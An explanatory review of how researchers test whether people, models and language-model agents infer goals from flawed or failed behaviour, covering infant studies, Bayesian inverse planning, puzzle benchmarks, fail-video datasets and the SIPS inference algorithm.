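# Testing whether language models and other systems can infer goals from flawed and failed behaviour

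## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour that falls short of it

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing, even when the agent makes mistakes or fails. For example, a man carries a stack of magazines to a cabinet, bumps into its closed doors, backs off, and bumps into them again. He never gets the magazines inside, but anyone watching can tell that he wants to put them there and that opening a door would help.

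In that scene, the goal, the plan, the actions and the outcome are different things. The goal is the state of the world the man wants, with the magazines in the cabinet. His plan is the course of action he has chosen, which leaves out opening the doors while he still has a hand free. His actions are the walking and bumping that a camera would record. The outcome is the state of the world at the end, with the doors shut and the magazines in his arms. An observer, whether a person, an algorithm or a language model, sees the actions and the outcome and has to infer the goal, usually by guessing the plan.

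*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) separates mistaken goals from mistaken plans and mistaken actions. Someone spelling a word with lettered blocks may have a misspelling in mind, so their goal is wrong for a while. Someone who leaves without their keys and locks themselves out has planned badly. Someone who drops a block has only slipped in carrying out an action. These mistakes can look alike to an observer. A person who turns back for their keys one step out of the door has probably just taken a step too many, while a person who turns back at the bus stop probably left without thinking about them.

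### Flawed behaviour and incomplete records

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of an agent's actions from which an observer must infer its goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a puzzle that makes the main distinctions easy to see. An agent walks through a grid to fetch one of several coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each door the agent opens uses up a key.

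Suppose the agent wants the blue gem, sets off towards it, and has to backtrack for the key to a second door before it gets there. This is a suboptimal demonstration, because the agent reaches the goal but takes more steps than necessary. Now suppose the agent spends its only key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, when it needed to collect two other keys first. It can no longer reach the gem, so this is a failed demonstration, one that ends without the agent reaching its goal. A demonstration can also count as failed when the goal is still achievable. The man at the cabinet has failed so far, although he could still put the magazines down and open the doors.

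Partially observed behaviour is different from flawed or failed behaviour. Suppose an agent collects every key in the right order and walks straight to the gem, but the tester deletes half the steps from the record. The agent's plan was still perfect, even though the observer saw only part of it. The same holds if the tester cuts the record off before the end, since the agent went on to succeed.

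Detours, failures and partial observations need different tests. When the agent succeeds after a detour, the last frame shows the goal, so the tester has to ask earlier, while the reason for the detour is still unclear. When the agent fails, the last frame doesn't show the goal and may suggest the wrong one. When the observer sees only part of the behaviour, it can assume the agent makes no mistakes and still infer the right goal, because the only difficulty is working out what happened in the missing parts.

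The last of these conditions has a long history in goal recognition, the branch of automated planning concerned with picking an agent's goal from a list, given some of the agent's actions. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, showed how to compute a probability for each goal on the list using existing planning software. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such methods assume the goal stays achievable, so they cannot identify a goal once the agent has made it impossible to reach. A good score on records with gaps is therefore weak evidence of how well an observer will handle real failures.

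### What toddlers do with a failed attempt

The human benchmark comes from children too young to explain what they see. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds with five objects made for the study, so that no child could have played with them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard, and another was a box with a recessed button and a stick for pressing it. The other three tasks were hanging a loop on a prong, lowering beads into a cylinder and fitting a square over a peg.

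Meltzoff divided the children into four groups of ten. The first group watched an adult perform each act three times. The second watched him try and fail three times. For example, his hand slipped off the dumbbell, or he brought the stick down beside the button. He missed in a different way each time, so his attempts did not get steadily closer to the right movement, and he did not show disappointment in his words or facial expression. The third group saw no demonstration, and the fourth saw the adult handle the objects for just as long without attempting anything in particular. Every child then had 20 seconds with each object.

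Children who had seen only failures performed an average of 4.0 of the five acts, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen successes and 1.2 and 1.0 for the two control groups. An inability to copy cannot explain why the children who had seen failures did not simply reproduce them, since nine of the ten children in the handling group copied at least one of the adult's arbitrary movements.

A second experiment, with sixty children and only the dumbbell, compared a person with a machine. Half the children saw a woman's hand slip off the end, and the other half saw mechanical pincers follow much the same path and slip off in the same way. Afterwards 60% of the first group pulled the dumbbell apart, against 10% of the second, although both groups had watched almost the whole time. Meltzoff concluded that the children treated human movements as having goals, but may not have credited the adult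 with an intention as a state of mind. The same caution applies when testing AI systems, because an observer can pass a test of goal inference without a full theory of other minds.

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, suspected that infants completed failed acts partly because of cues from the objects, not purely by inferring a goal. A failed attempt to put beads in a cylinder, for example, carries the beads to the rim, which may be enough to suggest the completed act. Using replicas of Meltzoff's objects, they showed one group of 19-month-olds each object only before and after the act, with a screen hiding the act itself. Those infants completed 48% of the acts, compared with 54% for infants who saw failed attempts and 25% for infants who saw the objects merely handled. With 17-month-olds, they had the experimenter hold the parts close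 together once, without trying to do anything. The infants completed 24 of 50 acts after that display and 22 of 50 after failed attempts.

With ten infants per group, these results cannot establish that the conditions are equivalent. But they leave open a simpler explanation for most of the objects, that the infants may have learned how the parts fit together and ignored the adult's goal. The case for goal inference is strongest for the dumbbell. Its parts start out joined, so bringing them close together doesn't show what to do with them, and it is the only object for which Meltzoff had the comparison with a machine.

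Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, measured a different response, helping. They showed 24 infants, again 18 months old, ten situations in which an adult was having trouble. One was the cabinet situation. In another, the adult dropped a marker and could not reach it. In a third, a book slipped off the stack he was building. In a fourth, a spoon fell through a hole into a box, and he tried to reach it through the hole, unaware of a flap in the side of the box.

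The design's strength is that each situation had a control version with nearly the same movements but no problem to solve. In the control versions, the adult threw the marker down on purpose, or bumped into the cabinet doors while trying to lift the magazines onto the top of the cabinet. An infant who just liked fetching things or opening doors would have done so equally in both versions. Each infant saw five situations in the problem version and five in the control version, so 12 infants saw each version of each task.

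In six of the ten tasks, the infants performed the helpful act reliably more often when the adult needed it, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. 84% of the helping acts came within the first ten seconds, before the adult had looked at the child or said anything about his problem. The other four tasks showed no reliable difference, which is hard to interpret because an infant who does not help may have missed the goal, or may have seen it but not known how to help or not wanted to.

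Three young chimpanzees, tested on similar tasks, helped reliably only when the human was reaching for something. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes the goal easier to understand. The arm also points straight at the object, so an observer could identify the goal in these cases with very little reasoning about plans.

Later work separates the goal from the action more clearly. In *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, Woo (2023) showed infants of 8 and 15 months a person trying and failing to open a box with a toy in it while two potential helpers watched. The toys then changed places. One helper opened the original box, completing the action the person had attempted, and the other opened the box that now held the original toy, helping the person get it. The two age groups judged the helpers differently, which fits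 a gradual growth in understanding of how means relate to ends. The swap is useful in test design because it distinguishes helping with the action from helping with the goal, which an ordinary failed attempt does not.

### Inverse planning in one line

Cognitive scientists and computer scientists have a common way of writing down what such an observer might be doing. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat it as planning run backwards. A planner starts from a goal and works out actions. The observer starts from the actions and asks, for each goal the agent might have, how probable those actions would be if the agent were planning for it. Bayes' rule then gives

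P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the actions. P(goal) is the prior, how plausible the goal was beforehand. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, which contains all the observer's assumptions about how agents in this setting turn goals into behaviour. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each candidate goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

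Suppose the man wants the magazines either inside the cabinet or on top of it, and the two goals are equally plausible at first. Suppose also that a person with full hands walks into the doors 30% of the time if he wants the magazines inside, and 5% of the time if he wants them on top. Multiplying each rate by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.15 and 0.025, so once the man walks into the doors, the posterior probability that he wants the magazines inside is 0.15 / 0.175, or about 86%.

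The answer also depends on the observer's theory of the agent. An observer who allows for clumsy lifting, but assumes that nobody ever forgets to open a door first, gives the bump a probability of zero under "inside". The posterior probability of "on top" is then 1, so the observer is certain of the wrong answer. If the observer allows for no mistakes, both products are zero and the rule gives no answer. The likelihood therefore has to allow for the kind of mistake the agent made, and models of flawed planners differ mainly in how they do this.

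Actions that an agent did not take are also evidence about its goal. In one of the mazes that Baker and colleagues showed to 16 adults, a figure walked round a wall that had a gap in it. The adults thought the figure was less likely to be heading for a goal beyond the gap than when the wall was solid, because it could have taken a short cut to that goal through the gap. The risk of failure can also be informative, even when the agent succeeds. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) showed infants of 12 to 15 months an animated character that jumped over trenches of different depths and never fell in. The infants worked out which goal the character preferred from how deep a trench it was willing to jump to reach each one.

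To use the rule on a computer, a researcher has to specify how the world works and which goals the agent might have. Researchers usually describe the world in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and others set out in a manual, *PDDL* (1998), for a planning competition that year. A PDDL description lists the facts that can hold and the actions an agent can take, each with preconditions and effects. For instance, unlocking a door might require the agent to stand next to it with a key, and afterwards the door is open and the key is gone. A goal is a condition on the facts, such as having the blue gem. Because the preconditions and effects are explicit, planning software can check after each step whether the goal is still reachable, so nobody has to judge by eye whether an attempt has failed.

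The second ingredient is a list of candidate goals, such as three gems or five words that an agent might be spelling. Alanqary and colleagues fix this list in advance and do not address how people come up with the candidates. A fixed list simplifies scoring, but it also makes the task easier, since a blind guess among three gems is right a third of the time, and Meltzoff's toddlers had no such list. Alanqary and colleagues also assume that the agent and observer have the same beliefs about the world, which rules out cases like the spoon in the box, where the adult failed because he did not know about the flap. Tests built on these assumptions cover a good deal of human fallibility, but less than the infants faced.

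### Why assistants need it

An assistant that treats the outcome of an action as its goal will help people repeat their mistakes. If it sees someone drop beads beside a cup, it will put more beads on the table. The risk is larger for systems that learn people's preferences from long records of behaviour. In MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals*, an account of the gem-puzzle research, Tan Zhi-Xuan warns that such a system may infer that people never wanted the goals they failed to reach. Zhi-Xuan gives the example of social media algorithms, which learn from unplanned, reflexive use and then encourage more of it. In the same article, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that once designers stop giving machines a fixed objective, inferring goals from human behaviour becomes a central problem for the field.

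A system could also make the opposite error, seeing mistakes too readily and overruling a person who meant exactly what they did, like an infant who hands back a marker that an adult threw away on purpose. A useful observer has to tell mistakes from deliberate acts, and a single right answer is poor evidence that it can. A model that names the blue gem may have worked out the agent's shortsighted plan, or it may have relied on a surface cue, such as which gem lay nearest when the agent stopped. A test has to rule out such cues before a right answer shows that the observer inferred the goal.

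## Making demonstrations that fail in known ways

A failed attempt doesn't end at its goal, so the tester needs another source for the right answer. Testers usually choose the goal first and then produce the behaviour. For example, a tester decides that the agent wants a red gem, then draws, computes or records an attempt that goes wrong, and keeps the goal as the answer key. This works well in small artificial worlds, but it gets harder as the mistakes become more natural, because the tester has less control over what goes wrong and is less certain what the agent wanted.

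### Two puzzles

Doors, Keys and Gems is the maze from the previous section, where using a key on the wrong door can make a gem permanently unreachable. A tester can set a trap by putting a door on the direct route to a gem and placing the keys the agent should collect first off to one side. An agent that judges its progress by distance alone will head for the door without collecting those keys.

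In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks into a tower that spells one of five English words, which the observer knows in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapted the puzzle from one that Ramírez and Geffner had used for goal recognition. The word reads from top to bottom, so an agent spelling "pear" has to start with the R. If the agent covers a block that it will need later, it has to clear that block again, which it can always do. No mistake is final, so a tester who wants a failed demonstration has to stop the record early.

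Block Words has the advantage of a richer set of goals. "Pear" and "reap" use the same four letters, so the observer has to track the order of the blocks as well as which ones the agent picks up. The puzzle also works without a short list of answers. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) had people guess the word themselves and found that misleading cues could lead them towards the wrong word first.

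Each puzzle has roughly 100,000 possible states, which is enough for a short-sighted plan to go wrong but few enough for a computer to work out what the agent should have done.

### Mistakes of goal, plan and action

Alanqary and colleagues modelled an agent that can make mistakes in its goals, its plans and its actions.

- **Goal.** At each step there is a small chance that the agent swaps its goal for a similar one, or swaps back. In Block Words the similar goal is the same word with its letters shuffled, so an agent that wants "pear" may spend a while building "paer".
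- **Plan.** The agent searches through a limited number of possibilities, follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and searches again when that plan runs out. In the gem puzzle a promising position is one close to the gem, measured as if all the doors were open. In Block Words the agent may overlook that stacking one block buries another.
- **Action.** Occasionally the agent does something other than what it planned, chosen at random from the actions available.

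The goals in the gem puzzle are too simple to confuse, so the model has only plan and action mistakes there.

Each puzzle had 16 trajectories, designed in four groups to test whether people allow for the same mistakes. In the gem puzzle, the agent acted optimally in the first group. In the second, it used up every key it could get and left its gem locked away. In the third, it took a few false steps and corrected itself, and in the fourth, it didn't plan far enough ahead and had to go back for a key. The four groups in Block Words were optimal trajectories, misspelled towers, towers that buried a block the agent still needed, and slips such as dropping a block in the wrong place or picking up the one next to it.

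The researchers recruited 20 people online for the gem puzzle and 32 for Block Words, and kept 18 and 27 after excluding those who failed the comprehension questions or scored too few points. The animations paused along the way, and at each pause participants picked the goal or goals they thought most likely. Participants earned points according to the probability their answer assigned to the true goal, and a dollar for every ten points, so they had a reason to admit uncertainty.

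In one of the irreversible failures, the agent wants the red gem, which lies behind more than one door. It uses a key on the first door without collecting two other keys, and gets stuck at the second. At step 8, when the first door opened, both people and the full model inferred that the red gem was the goal, although the agent could no longer reach it. An observer that assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent, which knows the value of every action and errs only through random slips, did worse. At the same step, this observer lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

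The trajectory therefore separates observers who look for a goal the agent can still achieve from observers who allow for a bad plan. However, a simpler method would also have given the answer red, because the agent was walking towards the red gem and an observer could have ignored the keys and judged only by the agent's direction of travel.

Across all 16 gem trajectories, the full model's answers correlated with the average human answers at r = 0.87, with a margin of 0.04 either way. Alanqary and colleagues then removed one kind of mistake at a time:

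| Trajectories | How the models compared with human answers |
|---|---|
| Gem puzzle, plan mistakes | The full model fitted best, both when the agent failed for good and when it backtracked. The models that allowed only for action mistakes did much worse. |
| Gem puzzle, action mistakes | The full model did slightly worse than the two models that allowed only for action mistakes. The model without action mistakes did much worse. |
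| Block Words, goal mistakes | The full model fitted best. |
| Block Words, plan and action mistakes | The full model did well, but other models were slightly ahead. The model without action mistakes did worst. |

The slight loss on action mistakes makes sense because a model that also allows for bad plans can wrongly attribute a simple slip to one.

In Block Words, the full model reached r = 0.86 overall, and the misspelled tower was the clearest evidence for it. Once the agent had stacked "paer" at step 7, people were confident that it was trying to spell "pear", and they stayed confident when it corrected the spelling at step 15. The Boltzmann model instead favoured words like "reap", because the agent could reach them from "paer" in fewer steps.

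The Boltzmann model also did surprisingly well on the planning mistakes in Block Words. Alanqary and colleagues suspect that these mistakes were too small, since the agent could undo them in one or two actions and they could pass for slips. If so, an observer could score well on these trajectories without modelling bad plans, even though the mistakes were labelled as planning mistakes.

The researchers chose each model's settings to fit the same human answers they then compared it with, so the correlations could partly reflect overfitting. In the gem puzzle, though, the full model stayed ahead with all but a few of the other settings they tried, so overfitting is unlikely to explain its whole advantage. A high correlation also shows only that a model answers as people do, not that it answers correctly.

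The researchers also asked people whether the agent had made a mistake in each of the last two animations. Nobody reported a mistake where there was none. When there was one, people noticed it 81% of the time in the gem puzzle and 70% of the time in Block Words, but they correctly identified action mistakes only 20% of the time. So people can infer a goal despite a mistake they cannot describe afterwards. Asking an observer to explain what went wrong is a harder test than asking only for the goal.

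### Failing because of a mistaken belief

The agents described so far know the layout of their world. A person can also plan well, act as planned, and fail because they are wrong about the facts.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, hid the keys in the gem puzzle inside boxes, so the player can be wrong about where a key is. In one example the player walks to box 3, finds it empty, and goes back past box 2 to box 1. This route makes sense if the player expected to find the key in box 3, but not if they already knew where it was. The observer has to infer the player's goal and beliefs together, because the same walk can point to different goals depending on what the player expected to find.

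People can also be wrong about how their actions work. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out that people tend to underestimate inertia, and that someone with mistaken beliefs about physics can choose actions that would be nearly ideal if those beliefs were right. They had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down between two flags. The researchers estimated the physics the players seemed to be assuming from how they pursued known goals. These assumptions explained the players' actions better than the game's actual physics did, and the researchers used them to infer where a player was trying to go and help steer the craft there.

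Mistaken belief is one of the easiest failures to produce on purpose. The tester can use a perfect planner and only has to hide information from it or give it false information. The answer key then needs to record the belief as well as the goal, because nobody can check why the agent went where it did without knowing what it believed.

### When one path fits several mistakes

A demonstration designed to show one mistake may fit another equally well. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give an example in which the inferred goal depends on which mistake the observer assumes. An agent looking for somewhere to eat takes a long route to a vegetarian café, although a shorter route would have led past a donut shop. It may want the café and be avoiding the temptation of the donuts. If the long route also passes a closed noodle shop,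 the agent may instead have wanted noodles and settled for the café when it found the shop closed. It might also like a longer walk, or have chosen its route more or less at random.

Evans and colleagues gave people different information about this path. In one experiment, people had seen the agent choose the café twice before and knew it had accurate information about the restaurants. They gave the highest ratings to the explanation that the agent was avoiding temptation. In another experiment, the noodle shop was closed, and people saw no earlier choices and weren't told that the agent knew the facts. When they wrote their own explanations, they mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The experiments differed in too many ways to show which piece of information mattered most, but they show that a designer can change the most plausible reading of a path without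 changing the path.

A designer can also change the path itself, for instance by having someone who forgot their keys walk as far as the bus stop before turning back. The extra distance makes it easier to tell a bad plan from random slips. Suppose an agent slips on 5% of its steps, the rate that best fitted the human answers in the gem puzzle, and each slip is equally likely to send it in any of three wrong directions. A slip in one particular direction then has a probability of 1 in 60. Suppose also that the agent has a 1 in 50 chance of making a bad plan that leads the same way. After one wrong step, the two explanations are about equally likely. Three slips in a row in that direction have a probability of 1 in 216,000, while the probability of a single bad plan that produces all three steps is still 1 in 50.

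Showing the same agent at several tasks also helps. Reddy and colleagues found that an agent's behaviour on a single task is consistent with too many strange beliefs. Whatever a player pressed in one game, they might have believed that every button leads straight to the target. It is much harder to explain the player's actions this way once they have pursued several different targets.

Some behaviour is ambiguous, and a good observer should be unsure about it. A test in which every mistake is obvious cannot detect observers who are certain even when they should be unsure. For ambiguous cases, the designer's chosen goal is a poor answer key on its own, and the spread of human answers is a better guide to how much doubt is reasonable.

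### Where the behaviour comes from

The table compares the main sources of flawed demonstrations.

| Source | Realism | Control over the mistake | Certainty about the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by hand | Limited to mistakes the designer thinks of | Complete | Complete, although the path may fit other goals too |
| Sampled from a model planner | As good as the planner | Over the kind and rate of mistakes | Complete, because the program stores the goal |
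| Recorded from people given a goal | High, within the puzzle | Little, beyond the choice of puzzle | High, if people pursue the goal they were given |
| Videos of everyday accidents | Very high | None | Low, because viewers have to guess the goal |
| Recorded from language-model agents | High for such agents, unclear for people | Some, through the task and its surroundings | Fairly high, although training may introduce other aims |

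Designing trajectories by hand is slow, which is one reason Alanqary and colleagues had only 16 per puzzle. A model planner can generate as many as needed, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sampled theirs from an agent that plans only a limited number of steps ahead. But the observer under test may use the same model of planning as the program that generated the data, which gives it an advantage it would not have when inferring people's goals.

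Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also recorded five people. Each person received a goal and a picture of the puzzle, and chose one action at a time. The 30 tasks per person covered five gem mazes with three goals each and three sets of blocks with five goals each. This is a simple way to get human mistakes with a known goal, but it probably lost some of the most useful ones. People could stop when the goal was no longer achievable, and the researchers mention saving the sequence of actions only once the person had reached the goal. A tester who wants real failures should keep the abandoned attempts as well.

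Videos offer far more variety. For *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) collected 20,338 clips, more than 50 hours in total, from YouTube compilations of "fail" videos. People in the clips fall off rafts and walk into barriers they have not seen. The causes include bad planning, clumsy execution, missing knowledge and bad luck. For the test set and part of the training set, three online workers per clip marked the moment when things started to go wrong, and they typically agreed to within about half a second.

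This collection doesn't record what people were trying to do. Epstein and Vondrick (2020), in *Learning Goals from Failure*, added this for 4,675 training videos and 3,404 test videos by asking viewers what the goal was and what went wrong. Chakravarthy, Fang and Yang (2022), in *Tragedy Plus Time*, limited the answers for 2,100 of the videos to 44 labels for the goal and 30 for what happened instead. In one clip, a man swings a bat at a ball and lands on his face. The goal is "hitting the ball", but an ordinary action-recognition system would label the whole scene a faceplant.

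These labels are sensible, but they come from observers doing the task under test, rather than from the people filmed. That hardly matters for a man swinging a bat at a ball. For less obvious behaviour, when a machine disagrees with the label, either the machine or the viewers may be wrong. Scores on such videos measure agreement with human observers, and the tester has no independent record of the goal to settle a dispute.

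### Language-model agents as demonstrators

Language-model agents make mistakes without being designed to, and the tester can write the goal into their instructions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, move through mazes one step at a time. The model saw the whole maze as text and had to reach a marked square. Its moves became less accurate as the researchers made the maze larger or added walls.

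They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It reached the goal 98.9% of the time, so nearly all of these demonstrations were suboptimal rather than failed. In a third maze, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, and the agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without the key, but with about 100 runs of each, that gap could easily be chance.

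An observer who watches an agent walk to a key will reasonably infer that the key is its goal. The test would count this as wrong, because the agent's instructions named only the goal square. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. If they are right, the agent was in some sense pursuing the key for a few steps, and the observer's inference was partly correct. Testers who assign a goal to a language-model agent therefore can't assume that the goal is the only influence on its behaviour.

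The same experiments offer a way to look for mistaken beliefs. The researchers trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, which gave them a rough map of where the model seemed to place the walls, the goal and itself. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the actual maze were right on this decoded map. The figure ranged from 37.4% in the mazes with the most walls to 88.4% in fairly open ones. Many of the errors therefore look like sensible moves based on a misreading of the maze.

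That reading is plausible, but the percentages are weaker evidence for it than they seem. In an open maze, two of the four directions often lie on a shortest route, so even an unrelated map would make some wrong moves look right. Overall, the actual maze accounted for slightly more of the moves than the decoded map did, at about 87% against 82.5%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing the map to give one position each for the agent and the goal. The map did better when they allowed several candidate positions, but that also makes a match easier to find.

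The strongest evidence that a model's internal map guides its moves would come from altering the map and seeing the moves change to match. In preliminary attempts, Arghal and colleagues could change the model's moves only by intervening in all the network's layers at once. When a player walks to an empty box, the tester knows what was hidden and can design the rest of the path to show what the player believed. With a language-model agent, the tester still has to estimate the belief behind a wrong move.

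## Computing the answer a good observer should give

The tester's chosen goal determines which answer is right, but not how sure an observer should be halfway through. An observer who is certain after two steps that the agent wants the blue gem is guessing, even if the guess is correct. Inverse planning gives a probability for every goal at every step, so researchers compare other observers' answers with it. These probabilities depend on the observer's theory of the agent, and two common theories can lead to opposite conclusions from the same move.

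### Agents that slip at random

The Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes only through random slips. Its likelihood is

P(a | s, g) = exp(α · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(α · Q(s, a′, g))

Here s is the current state of the puzzle, g is the goal and a is the action. Q(s, a, g) is how well the agent will do if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The sum runs over all the available actions. If the agent loses one point per step, Q is minus the number of steps on the shortest route to the goal that starts with a. α sets how reliable the agent is. When α is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

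Suppose α is 1 and the agent can step towards a gem or away from it. Stepping away makes the route two steps longer, one out and one back, so it is e⁻² (about 0.14) times as probable as stepping towards the gem.

This formula has several derivations, two of which are mentioned in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). One derives it as the maximum-entropy distribution that matches certain features of observed behaviour, and the other as a description of an agent that has to spend energy finding out which choice is best. The paper also argues that inferring people's values from their behaviour will take richer models.

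The formula handles failed plans badly because it assumes the agent knows Q. Such an agent has in effect already solved the puzzle. It knows that using its key on the wrong door will put the gem out of reach, so it would do so only through a random slip, and the formula makes the most damaging slips the rarest. An observer who assumes the agent acts this way will therefore treat a blunder on the way to a gem as evidence that the agent wants something else.

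*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes a related problem. An imaginary agent prefers an orange star to a blue one. In one maze the orange star is easy to find, and the agent goes to it. In a second maze the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to work out, and the agent settles for the blue star. Q is the same in both mazes, so the Boltzmann formula cannot explain the change.

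The formula also treats errors as independent, but people repeat theirs. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by one of three routes. On the fifth day, a Boltzmann model still predicts one route with high confidence because it cannot learn the walker's habits. The paper's alternative assigns probabilities to whole ways of behaving instead of single trips.

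Lowering α makes the Boltzmann observer more tolerant of mistakes, but it also weakens the evidence from good moves. When Alanqary and colleagues fitted the formula to human answers in the gem puzzle, the best value of α was 0.125. At that setting, a step in the wrong direction is 78% as probable as a step in the right one, so the observer learns little about the goal from either.

### Agents that stop planning too soon

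Zhi-Xuan and colleagues moved the randomness from the agent's actions to its planning. Their boundedly rational planner works as follows.

1. **It draws a search budget.** The budget is the number of states the agent will examine before it acts. It comes from a negative binomial distribution with two settings, r and q. After each state the agent carries on with probability q, and it gives up the r-th time it fails to carry on. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, the values used in most of the experiments, the average budget is 38 states.
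2. **It searches.** The agent uses A*, a standard planning algorithm that scores each state by adding the cost of getting there to an estimate of the distance left. Ordinary A* always explores the state with the lowest score next. The model picks states at random, with probability proportional to exp(−score/γ), so that it usually explores a promising one.
3. **It keeps a partial plan.** When the budget runs out, the agent stops at the last state it selected and adopts the route to that state as its plan.
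4. **It acts and plans again.** The agent follows the plan exactly. When the plan ends, or something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and searches from where it stands.

At these settings, the budget is fewer than ten states about 10% of the time and at least a hundred about 4% of the time. The gem puzzle has roughly 100,000 states, so the agent often acts before it has found a complete route.

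Most of the mistakes come from combining a small search budget with a crude estimate of distance, rather than from noise in the search. At γ = 0.1, the usual setting, the noise is so low that a state that scores one step worse is e⁻¹⁰ times as likely to come next, or less than 1/20,000 as likely. In the gem puzzle, the distance estimate is often just the number of squares to the gem, ignoring walls and doors. The square behind the first door looks promising by this measure, so an agent whose budget runs out there will plan to open that door without accounting for the second one.

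### One key, two gems

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of theory matters. Gem A is behind two doors, and gem B lies in the open. The observer initially thinks the agent is equally likely to want either gem. The agent has one key and uses it to open the first door.

| | Short-sighted planner | Boltzmann agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of opening the door if the goal is A | 0.40 | 0.02 |
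| Probability of opening the door if the goal is B | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Posterior probability of A | 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89 | 0.02 / 0.07 ≈ 0.29 |

The priors are equal, so they cancel out. Under both theories, an agent heading for B has little reason to open the door. The theories differ on an agent that wants A. The short-sighted planner is quite likely to open a door that brings it closer, while the Boltzmann agent takes into account that this ruins its chances. An observer who assumes the short-sighted planner therefore becomes fairly confident of A, while one who assumes the Boltzmann agent starts to favour B.

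The observer doesn't have to be sure that the agent is short-sighted. If it gives each theory a 50% chance, the probability of opening the door under A is the average of 0.40 and 0.02, which is 0.21, and the posterior for A is 0.21 / 0.26, or about 0.81. Even if it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the agent is short-sighted, the posterior is 0.54, slightly in favour of A. Allowing for some bad planning is enough to stop the observer from taking a blunder as evidence for the wrong goal.

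### Following many guesses at once

In a real puzzle, nobody can write down numbers like 0.40 directly, because the same move could come from many different plans, each with its own budgets and searches, and an exact calculation would have to add them all up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate the answer with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, or SIPS. It is a particle filter, meaning it keeps a set of weighted guesses, or particles, and updates them as evidence arrives. Each particle contains a guess about the agent's goal and a guess about its plan so far.

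SIPS starts by drawing goals from the prior, before it has any plans. Most experiments used ten particles for each possible goal, so three gems required 30 particles. The algorithm then repeats the same cycle for every observed step.

SIPS first extends any particle's plan that doesn't cover the next step. It runs the bounded planner for that particle's goal and adds the new partial plan to the old one. It leaves the other plans unchanged. This saves a lot of computing because the observer never has to solve the whole puzzle for every goal in advance.

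Next, SIPS reweights the particles. Each particle predicts where the agent should now be, and SIPS multiplies its weight by the probability of the actual observation given that prediction. The model allows for only a little error in what the observer sees, so a particle that places the agent one square away from its true position loses weight by a factor of about 3,000 compared with one that places it correctly. Adding up the weights of all the particles with the same goal gives the posterior for that goal.

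Over time, a few particles may hold nearly all the weight. When the effective number of particles falls below a quarter of the total, SIPS resamples by drawing a new collection from the old one in proportion to weight, which tends to copy good guesses and drop bad ones.

This can leave the observer with no particle for the true goal if the agent behaves oddly early on. SIPS therefore has an optional step, rejuvenation, that adds new guesses. The step either proposes a goal near the agent's current position or replans from roughly where a particle's prediction went wrong. SIPS then uses a statistical acceptance rule to keep or reject the change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this step is needed to handle highly suboptimal and failed plans, but they left it out of their main accuracy tests because it is slow and hard to tune.

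### What SIPS gets right

The comparison with people used ten trajectories in the gem puzzle, six of them suboptimal or failed. Eight people took part according to the main text, but five according to the supplement. They rated the three gems every six steps. Across all the trajectories, SIPS correlated with the average human answers at r = 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann observer. This pilot study was too small to establish much on its own, but the later experiments by Alanqary and colleagues are consistent with its results.

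Individual trajectories show where the difference comes from. In the failed attempt at the blue gem from the first section, the agent turns towards the first door at step 19 and uses its only key there at step 21. SIPS identifies the blue gem as the goal when the agent turns, and its answer doesn't change after the gem is out of reach. The Boltzmann observer rates the red gem most likely throughout, at first because the observer's values shrink with distance, which favours goals the agent can reach quickly. After step 21 the observer's answer stops changing because no gem is reachable and every action is equally worthless.

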